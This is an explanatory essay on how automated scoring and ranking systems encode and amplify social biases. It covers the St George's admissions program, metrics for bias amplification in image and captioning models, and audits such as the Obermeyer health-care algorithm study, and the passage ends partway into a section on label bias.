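# How automated decision systems encode and amplify social values unnoticed: documented cases and methods of measurement

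## What it means for an automated system to encode and amplify a value

An automated decision system is a computer program that scores, ranks or selects people or content, either in place of a human judge or to advise one. Employers use such programs to sort job applications, welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation, and social media companies to order the posts in a feed. Every such program puts some people or posts ahead of others, and so follows some standard of who or what deserves more, which is what "value" means here. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more broadly, for whatever people "consider important in life". The narrower sense is useful because an outsider can check it against a program's outputs.

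A program can follow a value that nobody wrote down. If a bank's managers have for years been reluctant to lend in one district, a program trained on their decisions will tend to rate that district lower, even if the programmer has never heard of their reluctance. Documented cases go back to the 1980s, and most raise the same two questions: whether the program reproduced a value or strengthened it, and who failed to notice.

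### From a goal to a ranked list

Builders usually begin with a goal that no database records, such as hiring "good" salespeople. In an example from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an employer wants personable applicants but cannot say how to measure personability, so it settles for predicted sales figures, which are easier to monitor. Sales figures then become the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. They are also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the employer cares about. Whoever chose this proxy also decided, probably without realizing it, that a person who helps colleagues sell earns no credit for it.

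A team building a model can replace its original goal with a series of proxies, each chosen for a practical reason. Passi and Barocas describe a case from a large American e-commerce company, where one of them spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers wished to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team took quality to mean that a dealer could finance the person. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the team used credit scores instead. People in the business believed that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, so the team finally set out to predict which side of 500 a person's score fell on. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely made such choices with ethical considerations in mind. The company halted the project because the model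 did hardly better than chance near the cut-off, so the case documents the team's choices but not any harm to borrowers.

Labels cause a further problem when they are less accurate for some groups than for others. Arrests, for example, are often used to measure crime, but police do not arrest evenly. A model trained on arrests repeats this unevenness, and its builders will not find the problem in their accuracy figures because the test cases have the same faulty labels. A health-care model that predicts a patient's costs instead of medical need has a similar problem.

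Besides the label, builders choose the inputs and what *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls the prediction universe, roughly the set of cases about which the model makes predictions. Training then adjusts the model to minimise some measure of error, often an average over everyone. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that using an average is a choice, though builders take it for granted, and that it favours the majority because a large group dominates an average.

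Stinson's clearest illustration, taken from Ghadiri and colleagues, uses artificial data and involves no human prejudice. A standard method, k-means, sorts points into a fixed number of clusters by minimising the total distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and the method is set to find two clusters, both centres land inside the large group and every member of the small group ends up far from either. A modest change to the formula gives each group its own centre. Some preferences at this stage are not obviously moral. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) counts the choice between predictive power and parsimony as also a choice between values, in this case cognitive ones.

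A constraint on a model can encode a value as much as the measure of error can. When the pandemic stopped British school-leaving exams in 2020, officials used a model to adjust teachers' grades and tied its predictions closely to each school's past results. A school that had never produced a top grade could not receive one that year, however good the student. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Stinson points out that the historical data were complete. The unfairness came from using a school's record to cap an individual's mark.

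The model's output is a score, and someone has to turn scores into treatment. Where places are scarce or a flag triggers an investigation, the operator sets a threshold, the score above which the program selects a case. Feeds need an order instead. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, describe how Twitter's published algorithm predicts, for every post, the probability that the user will reply, share it, visit the author's profile, give negative feedback and so on. In the simplest version a platform then adds the predictions up with weights:

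score = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(negative feedback) + …

The weights set how much each predicted response counts, and w₃ is normally negative. If w₁ is ten times w₂, the platform treats a likely reply as worth ten likely shares, whether or not anyone there would defend that as a judgment about what people should read. On most platforms, the weights mainly reward engagement, meaning clicks, replies and other signs of attention.

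The last step is how staff use a score, which can change what the score means. A score influences decisions less when staff consult it while reading a file than when they have stopped reading files.

### Encoding, amplification and the baseline

A system encodes a value when its outputs systematically follow that value, whether or not anyone chose it. It amplifies the value when its outputs follow it more strongly than the baseline used for comparison does.

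Suppose 100 men and 100 women, equally qualified, apply each year for 100 places. Past selection panels gave men 60 places. A model trained on the panels' decisions gives men 75. Qualifications cannot explain why men get more places than women, so the model encodes the panels' preference for men, and it amplifies that preference by 15 places. If it had given men 60, it would have encoded the preference without amplifying it.

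The model gives men 75 of the 100 places, 25 more than equal qualifications would suggest. Compared with a profession that is 80 per cent male, however, the same result looks like a small step towards balance. The claim that the model amplifies a preference for men is therefore incomplete unless it states what the model is being compared with.

A model trained on a 60–40 record can favour men more heavily than the record does. Suppose its only input is sex. It learns that men had a 60 per cent chance of a place and women 40 per cent. If it ranks the applicants by that chance and fills 100 places from the top, every place goes to a man. The all-male list is also the most accurate prediction of the panels' decisions. It matches them for 60 per cent of applicants, whereas a lottery that admitted men and women at the panels' own rates would match them for only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).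 Adding inputs that distinguish individual candidates lowers the male share, which might settle at 75 per cent, for example.

Researchers who study image recognition measure "bias amplification" relative to the training data. Bias here means a systematic difference in outputs between groups, measured against a stated standard. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model assigning a label to men and women at different rates does not amplify bias if the rates in its training data differ in the same way. Researchers can therefore measure amplification without first agreeing on what fairness requires, but a model that exactly reproduces the prejudice in its training data shows no amplification.

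Social media has no obvious baseline for measuring amplification, because nobody can say how many people ought to have seen a given post. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* suggests several possible comparisons, including a reverse-chronological feed, a random selection and an earlier version of the same recommender, and treats none as the correct one. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*, a chronological feed rewards accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral. It also has no defence against spam, and on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new item would be close to useless. Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* adds that a measurement has to specify what "the algorithm" refers to, since a platform delivers content through several surfaces, each with its own technical components.

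### Why deleting an attribute does not delete its influence

The obvious way to fix the admissions model is to remove sex from its inputs. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or ethics restricts treating people differently because of it. The idea that a system is fair if it never receives protected attributes is called "fairness through unawareness".

Leaving demographics out of a system's inputs fails to prevent bias because other inputs carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and notes that it can affect decisions without anyone recognising it. Its example is redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a résumé and a person's browsing history as further examples.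 *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) finds that leaving demographics out reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient, because features such as location remain.

In the constructed example, the forms would still mention a girls' school, a netball team or a break in employment. Because the panels turned women down more often, these details predict rejection, and a model trained to predict the panels' decisions will give lower scores to applications that contain them. Deleting information from the forms changes the model's inputs but not its labels, which are the panels' decisions and reflect their preference.

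Even weak proxies can matter, because a model can combine dozens of them. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. A surname's first letter alone is a poor guide to any individual's race, since most Asian Americans have surnames that begin with other letters.

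### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and an admissions assessor there, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of some 2,500 applicants a year on the written form alone, and about 70 per cent of the rest received an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to mimic them, and ran it alongside the human assessors in 1979. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

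The application form contained nothing about race, but the program derived it from surname and place of birth (Lowry and Macpherson, *A Blot on the Profession*, editorial, *British Medical Journal*, March 1988, reproduced in the AI Incident Database). A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 and seeing questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked the administrator, William Evans, to enter the applicant as a white man. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap is the sum of the two penalties. Collier and a colleague,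 Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body responsible for such complaints. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. A minister's written answer four days later, recorded in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), confirms that the school accepted the allegations as proven. Up to 60 of the 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin.

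Lowry and Macpherson were sure that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...", because its gradings had a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's. This is good evidence that the program encoded the panel's prejudice, but much weaker evidence that it did not amplify it. IEEE Spectrum presents the figure as the share of cases in which program and panel agreed. On that reading, they disagreed about 100 to 200 applicants in every 2,000, well above the 60 whom the program may have shut out unfairly. If the disagreements leaned one way, the program could have been considerably harsher or milder than the panel with the same rate of agreement. Only a breakdown of the disagreements by sex and origin would settle the question, and once the program had taken over all the initial screening, there were no new human gradings to compare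 it with.

Although St George's had discriminated, it admitted more minority students than at least one of its neighbours. Of its students, 12 per cent had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson saw that this comparison settles little, because the share of minority students has to be judged against their share of applicants, which nobody had recorded. The national application form didn't ask about race, which prevented anyone from counting minority applicants but didn't stop race from affecting the program's decisions. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form.

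### Where a bias comes from, and who knew

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), sorted unfair biases by their origin. Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the people who design the software, before the software exists. The preferences of the St George's assessors are an example. Technical bias comes from limits and shortcuts in the hardware or software, such as a screen too small to show every option or a formal rule that captures a loose concept badly. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, when their abilities or values differ from what the designers expected, for example when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

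Stinson thinks that classifying bias as pre-existing, technical or emergent is a good start but too coarse. The smartphone app Street Bump illustrates the problem. It detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to help a city direct its road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy districts, so the reports came disproportionately from there. One could call this pre-existing bias (unequal wealth), technical bias (dependence on certain phones) or emergent bias (a mismatch between real and expected users). Stinson would instead ask separately at which stage of the system the bias occurs and who, if anyone, is to blame for it.

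Blame depends a good deal on who knew, and three parties may be unaware: the builder, the operator whose staff run the system, and the person it affects. At St George's, the builder, Franglen, knew about the rules on names and birthplaces. According to IEEE Spectrum, he assured an internal review that they came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. Many staff did not know what the program contained. Evans did, and raised concerns in 1984; Collier quotes an internal memo in which Evans's line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. The applicants had no way of knowing. "Unnoticed" is therefore a fairly accurate description for the applicants and much of the staff, but not for Franglen or Evans's manager.

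### Finding a value is not yet finding a fault

A sceptic could say that auditors who find a value in a ranking have discovered nothing, because every ranking puts something first and so embodies some value. People who design feeds say much the same. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (Stanford HAI, 2023) states that "There is no 'neutral' here", and Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a system that avoids "bad" content without also defining "good", because the program needs some objective. A platform told to stop optimising for engagement still has to choose what to optimise for instead.

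The objection is correct. A critic therefore has to make an argument about the particular value and the particular use, and an operator cannot answer a complaint by calling the ranking neutral. Passi and Barocas supply such an argument for hiring. An employer may have a rational, defensible reason for picking a label that correlates with sex, but the case against the employer gets much stronger if another label would have served the business equally well with a smaller gap between the groups. Friedman and Nissenbaum's test is whether the system denies someone a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Both tests require facts about what the system is for and what the alternatives were, in addition to its outputs.

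Stinson's example of alphabetical order shows that the effect of a sorting rule depends heavily on how it is used. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes by surname, then could not hire teachers fast enough for the classes at the end of the list. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Stinson had once supervised a university exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical section of a large mathematics course. All but one of the roughly 80 students there whose names began with Z were Asian. They had the same desks, lighting and paper as everyone else, so the sorting put no one at a disadvantage.

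## Comparing a model's outputs with its training data

Researchers who train their own models have both the training data and the model's outputs, so they can make the comparison that was missing at St George's. They count how often a label occurs with a group in each, then subtract the training-data figure from the output figure. A positive difference counts as bias amplification. Most of their experiments use photographs of people cooking or playing tennis, where errors do little harm, but the same calculation applies to a model that scores job applicants.

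### Why a model exaggerates its data

The all-male list in the admissions example came from always choosing the likelier answer, which turns a 60 per cent chance into a definite yes. Better inputs reduce the effect. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out by how much for an idealised case, in which the inputs for two classes follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages. The further apart the averages are, the more the inputs reveal about the class. If 60 per cent of examples belong to class A, their formula gives these results for the most accurate classifier possible:

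| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Share of examples the classifier puts in class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 4 | 60% |

No other classifier makes fewer errors on these data, so removing the excess means accepting more errors. Leino and colleagues therefore call this part of amplification unavoidable. It gets worse as the split becomes more lopsided. With a 75–25 split and averages half a standard deviation apart, the classifier puts nearly everything in the larger class.

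Partly random labels have the same effect as poor inputs. If two assessors would often disagree about the same form, a model cannot predict the random part of their decisions, so its best guess is the more common outcome for similar forms. A model that predicted every label correctly would show no amplification, since its outputs would match the record.

Some amplification is avoidable. Leino and colleagues also studied gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. When training examples are scarce, it gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If most of these features point towards one class, the model over-predicts that class, even if the two classes are equally common in the data. In one of their test models, a network that sorted celebrity photographs into "attractive" and not, removing the overweighted features eliminated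 95 per cent of the excess predictions.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses* that, when data contain a large group and a small one, standard training can go through a long phase in which the model has learned little beyond the majority's traits. They also derive a minimum for how much more training the model needs to get past this phase. A builder who stops early to save money may therefore produce a model that treats everyone as a member of the majority.

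### The cooking photographs

The metric that started this line of research comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs whose labels name an activity and the kind of person doing it. For each activity they calculated what share of the people were women:

b(cooking, woman) = cooking pictures with a woman ÷ cooking pictures with a woman or a man

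The comparison subtracts the share of women among cooks in the training labels from their share in the labels that a trained model gave to new pictures. Women were 67 per cent of the cooks in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the model's labels, so the ratio of women to men rose from about two to one to about five to one.

The increase averaged 0.050, or five percentage points, across all activities. It was larger for strongly skewed activities than for mildly skewed ones, averaging 0.072 where one sex made up at least 70 per cent of the people. On COCO, an image collection with labels for everyday objects, the average increase was 0.036.

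Cooking became the standard example, but it isn't typical, since only 46 per cent of the activities showed any amplification. The model was also inaccurate, scoring about 24 per cent on a measure that required both the activity and the person or thing in a given role to be right. A model that is so often uncertain has many chances to default to whatever is common, as we would expect from the likelier-label mechanism.

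Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification by adjusting the model's answers for a whole batch of pictures at once, so that the share of women in each activity stayed close to the share in the training data. On new pictures, this cut the average amplification by 40 to 48 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Which way the influence runs

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reexamined the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released and found three faults in the metric.

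The measure counts only groups with more than an equal share of a label, which with two groups means more than half. Wang and Russakovsky constructed a case with three groups in which a model never assigns a label to one group and always assigns it to another, yet scores zero because the share of the group with the most is unchanged.

The metric also does not account for how common each group is. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men make up 71 per cent of the people in the collection. Men appear in only 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, so a person pictured with an oven is more likely to be a woman than a person in the collection as a whole. The metric still classes ovens as a male object because 56 per cent is more than half. The model labelled too few men in oven pictures, which strengthened the association between ovens and women, but the metric counts this as a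 reduction in bias of 0.10.

The last fault of this comparison is that it merges two different mistakes. In pictures that the model labelled as containing a keyboard, the share of men rose from 70 to 83 per cent. This happened because the model predicted "man" for 78 per cent of the pictures with a keyboard, instead of 70 per cent. It detected too few keyboards in pictures of men (in 0.20 per cent of them, when 0.32 per cent had one). A reader who saw only the overall rise would probably conclude the opposite, that the model detects keyboards that aren't there when a picture shows a man. A developer who responded by retraining the object detector would have been fixing the wrong component.

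Wang and Russakovsky's own metric therefore has a separate score for each direction. The score for influence running from the attribute A (here, sex) to the task T (here, the activity or object) is:

BiasAmp(A→T) = 1/(number of groups × number of tasks) × Σ [ y·Δ − (1 − y)·Δ ]

Δ = P(model assigns the task | group) − P(task is true | group)

The sum runs over every pairing of a group with a task. For each pair, y is 1 if the group and task occur together in the data more often than expected by chance, given how common each is, and 0 otherwise. Amplification therefore means a positive Δ for a positively associated pair or a negative Δ for a negatively associated one. For the opposite direction, T→A, Δ is the model's rate of predicting the group, given the task, minus the true rate.

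Their running example is a collection with 40 women, of whom 30 are painting, and 40 men, of whom 10 are painting. Suppose a model labels every man correctly but labels 36 of the 40 women, or 90 per cent, as painting. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and y is 1 because painting is more common among the women than among the men. For men, Δ is 0. Averaging over the two groups gives an amplification of 0.075.

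If the model instead labels only 24 women as painting, it again makes at least six errors, so the difference in accuracy between men and women could be the same in both cases. The amplification score is designed to distinguish them, and is 0.075 when the model labels 36 women as painting and −0.075 when it labels 24. Zhao's metric gives 0.033 for the 36-woman case, because women make up 36 of the 46 predicted painters, or 78 per cent, up from 75. Amplification figures from different metrics are not comparable, even when they describe the same predictions.

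*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts the directional idea to software that marks the work of pupils still learning English. The score is the gap between the model's marks for these pupils and for others, minus the same gap in the marks it was trained on. Splitting this difference by type of error makes it more useful to a school. Amplification arises when the software more often gives undeserved high marks to other pupils and more often withholds deserved high marks from English learners.

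### Moving one threshold

The most damaging finding for the early results is that measured amplification can depend largely on a model's decision threshold, a setting that few people would think to report. Zhao and colleagues' model labelled 75.6 per cent of the people in COCO as men, although only 71.2 per cent were. Without retraining the model, Wang and Russakovsky moved its threshold for "man" until it predicted men at the true rate. On Zhao's metric, this reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the remedy Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification had lowered it only to 0.021.

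Nearly all of the measured amplification in COCO thus came from a cut-off that was slightly too low. The original outputs could still do harm, since anyone who used the model at its default setting would have received them. But an amplification figure describes a model together with a threshold, so an operator who set a different threshold could get a different result from the same model. The 0.001 is also an average, which can be near zero even if amplification remained for some objects and reversed for others.

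Because training starts from random settings, two runs of the same procedure can produce equally accurate models that amplify a pattern to different degrees. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to recognise whether a celebrity looked young or had a big nose. The ranges of results overlapped so much that they could not say which kind amplified more, but changing the make-up of the training data had an effect large enough to distinguish from random variation. They also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no error bars for a fairness measure, so readers of those papers can't tell a real difference from chance.

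### When amplification appears

Photographs of people contain too many uncontrolled clues for researchers to isolate the cause of amplification. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They randomly divided the contents of standard collections of small images into two classes and inverted some of the images, a change that a network detects easily. In a typical experiment, they inverted 20 per cent of one class and 80 per cent of the other. Inversion then became a clue to the class, although it had nothing to do with what the image showed.

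When inversion carried no information, there was no amplification. In between that and the extreme where inversion fully determined the class, the networks consistently exaggerated the link, and for most of the range they exaggerated it more the stronger it was. The other results were less regular:

- **Capacity.** Amplification was lowest for medium-sized networks and rose in both directions. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks lean on inversion because they can't extract much else, while large ones have room to use it as an extra clue that makes their answers more confident.
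- **Amount of data.** Beyond a certain point, more training pictures meant less amplification. Very small training sets also produced little, probably because the networks hadn't learned the link in the first place.
- **Overconfidence.** The relation was weak. Among the larger networks, those that overstated their certainty also tended to amplify more.
- **Accuracy.** Amplification usually fell as accuracy improved during training. But the setting that minimised it was not the one that gave the best accuracy, so a builder may have to give up a little of one for the other.

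Amplification depended mostly on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, the networks relied on inversion and strongly amplified its link with the class, then gradually learned to use the content of the picture. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the content was the group, the networks weakened the link early in training. They also blended two pictures, one showing the class and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification was negative while the class picture dominated and became positive as the group picture came to dominate.

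If this carries over to decisions about people, it is a problem, because a person's sex or age is often easier to infer from an application than their competence. Hall and colleagues tested only image tasks with two classes and two groups, so we don't yet know whether it carries over.

### Guessing the attribute from the outputs

Metrics that count pairs of labels can't detect a pattern that nobody labelled. For example, an image collection may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, with unlabelled children in many of the kitchens. A model trained on it may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, that model will label too many women as cooking.

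Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, suggested this explanation for a result that surprised them. Their method uses a second model, the "attacker", which tries to guess the sex of the person in a picture from the activity or object labels alone. Its success rate with the true labels is the dataset leakage. Its success rate with the first model's outputs is the model leakage. The true labels have an unfair advantage, because they contain no mistakes, so Wang and colleagues corrupted them at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. Then they subtracted:

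amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

On imSitu, the attacker guessed the person's sex correctly 56 per cent of the time from the corrupted labels, not much better than chance, and 77 per cent of the time from the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues then discarded pictures until every activity had as many men as women, and retrained the model. The two figures fell to 53 and 75 per cent, so balancing the data did not narrow the gap between them.

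Part of the gap may come from the format of the attacker's inputs. The attacker used yes-or-no labels when tested on the data but raw numerical scores when tested on the model, and the scores carry more information. This is less of a problem when comparing balanced with unbalanced data, because the same mismatch is present in both cases.

Leakage doesn't reveal which way the influence runs. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, tried to combine it with direction in a metric called Directional Predictability Amplification. To measure influence from attribute to task, they train two attackers that both start from the person's true attribute. One predicts the true outcome and the other predicts the model's outcome. If Ψ(data) and Ψ(model) are their success rates, again after matching for accuracy, then:

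DPA = (Ψ(model) − Ψ(data)) ÷ (Ψ(model) + Ψ(data))

The DPA score lies between −1 and 1, and a given increase in bias has a larger effect on it when the data were nearly unbiased. Tokas and colleagues checked it on nine image networks, which they first ranked by a separate test of how strongly gender influenced each network's choice of activity. DPA ranked the networks in the same order on balanced data and swapped one neighbouring pair on unbalanced data.

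Tokas and colleagues' test on criminal records is harder to interpret. It used records of people whom American courts had scored with COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The researchers selected the records so that exactly half of the Black people and half of the white people had been rearrested, then trained a decision tree on age and criminal history. The tree predicted rearrest for 46 per cent of the Black people and 35 per cent of the white people, an 11-point gap that was absent from the data. Wang and Russakovsky's metric is nevertheless zero. Because the data contain no association between race and rearrest, the formula has no direction in which to measure amplification, and the changes cancel out.

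Much of DPA's score of 0.100 could reflect a general shift towards leniency and have little to do with the gap, even though it looks like the better answer. The tree predicted "no rearrest" for most people of both races, so an attacker judged on accuracy would do best by guessing "no rearrest" every time, regardless of race.

Tokas and colleagues themselves advise against using DPA for hiring. If 200 men and 100 women apply and a quarter of each group is hired, DPA classifies the data as biased because the numbers in the four combinations of gender and hiring outcome differ. Wang and Russakovsky's metric classifies the data as unbiased because the hiring rates are equal, and most people who worry about discrimination in hiring would agree.

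Analyses of the same records can also differ on whether a model amplifies disparity. In the full data, without balancing, the rearrest rates of Black and white people were 14 percentage points apart, and the decision tree's predictions narrowed the gap to 7. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found that logistic regression widened the disparity. A ratio that would be 100 per cent if both races fared equally was 48 per cent in the training data and 37 per cent in the model's predictions. The two analyses used different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that models trained on such records amplify the racial disparity in them.

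### Captions, pictures and text

Captioning models produce free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to count. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) adapts leakage to captions. It blanks out words such as "woman" and "he", has an attacker predict the person's sex from the rest of the sentence, and compares the attacker's success on generated and human-written captions.

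If a model captions an image "a woman holding a knife", it may have inferred the knife from the woman or the woman from the knife, and a leakage score can't distinguish the two. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, built a metric that can and applied it to 13 captioning models. Ten of these were trained on the human captions that served as the baseline. All ten linked people's sex to particular objects less than the human writers did, but eight were more inclined than the writers to infer sex from the objects. The other three models were trained on different data, so Nair and colleagues do not call their differences from the human captions amplification.

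In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out that some studies of image generators compare generated pictures of, say, surgeons with employment statistics instead of training data. Such a comparison can show that men are overrepresented in the generated pictures, but they may have been just as overrepresented in the training pictures. Even a comparison with the training data can mislead if the test prompts differ from the training captions. Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, learned from pictures with detailed captions, but researchers usually test it with short prompts that don't mention gender. Seshadri and others, cited by Roos and colleagues, found that much of the apparent amplification disappeared, though not all of it, once they allowed for this mismatch.

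Roos and colleagues got something close to the threshold result in their own experiments. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it in steps. The user or operator can change the number of steps, how much fresh noise enters along the way and how strictly the picture must follow the prompt. Changing such settings could strengthen or weaken the model's bias without any change to the trained model itself. People normally choose these settings for speed and picture quality, so an operator could make the pictures more or less stereotyped without intending to.

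The right baseline for text is often unclear. For example, no fact determines which pronoun belongs in a sentence about an unnamed nurse. Wang and Russakovsky had a small language model fill in pronouns for a list of occupations and scored the same outputs against three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", and 0.037 compared with how often the pronouns and occupations occur together in Wikipedia, part of the model's training text. It was −0.125 compared with American employment figures, which would mean the model weakens the association between gender and occupation.

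The review *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) concludes that studies of language models typically find effects exaggerated relative both to the training data and to the people who produced it. It therefore argues that cleaner data alone won't solve the problem. Comparing a model with people is much easier than comparing it with its training data. Researchers can put the same questions to volunteers and to a chatbot, but they can rarely count anything in the enormous and mostly unpublished text from which a commercial model learned.

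### A faithful copy scores zero

When researchers use any of these metrics as intended, they treat the training data as the standard. This is reasonable for photographs, because a picture either shows a woman painting or it doesn't, and there would be no grounds to criticize a model that got every picture right. The training data can be an unsuitable standard when it records decisions about people, since those decisions may have been unjust.

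Wang and Russakovsky applied their metric to the actual risk ratings from COMPAS and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold. At every realistic threshold, there was also a large racial difference in false positives, meaning people rated high risk who did not reoffend. They warn against treating the near-zero score as evidence of fairness, and add that one could even call a model unfair *because* it shows no amplification, since it then reproduces past bias unchanged. Hall and colleagues likewise note that if an advantaged group received the preferred outcome more often in the training data, a model scores zero on their measure only if it continues to give that group the outcome more often.

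If the St George's program had matched the panel on every form, its amplification would have been zero, but applicants with non-European names would still have lost interviews.

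## Auditing the records of deployed scoring systems

An auditor needs information from outside a model's training labels to find an injustice that the model has copied from them. Once a system is in use, records of what later happened to the people it scored may contain this information, such as whether a patient fell ill or whether the police rearrested a defendant. Few researchers obtain these records, because most scoring systems are commercial products and their owners rarely release the scores. The best-known exceptions concern American patients, defendants and job applicants.

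### Patients with equal scores

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

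The software received no information about race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, these patients would be equally ill on average. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Because this count includes only conditions that doctors had diagnosed, the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

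The cause was the label the software was built to predict, a patient's total medical costs for the coming year. It predicted these about equally well for both races. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect forecast of costs would have ranked them lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data can't separate these.

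In effect, the software treated patients as more deserving of help if the health system was likely to spend more on them. It reproduced the racial gap in spending but hardly amplified it.

To estimate the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the 97th-percentile cut-off. They replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

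No working model produced the 46.5 per cent. To see what a developer could achieve by choosing a different label, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
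|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, though it stayed well below the figure from the swaps. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that even an insurer that wanted only to cut its bills would have reason to consider a label other than total costs, because these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending.

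The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors could have corrected the score, because most enrolment decisions passed through them, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and a gap that small could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

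### When extra inputs make things worse

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that trying to compensate for it with more data can backfire.

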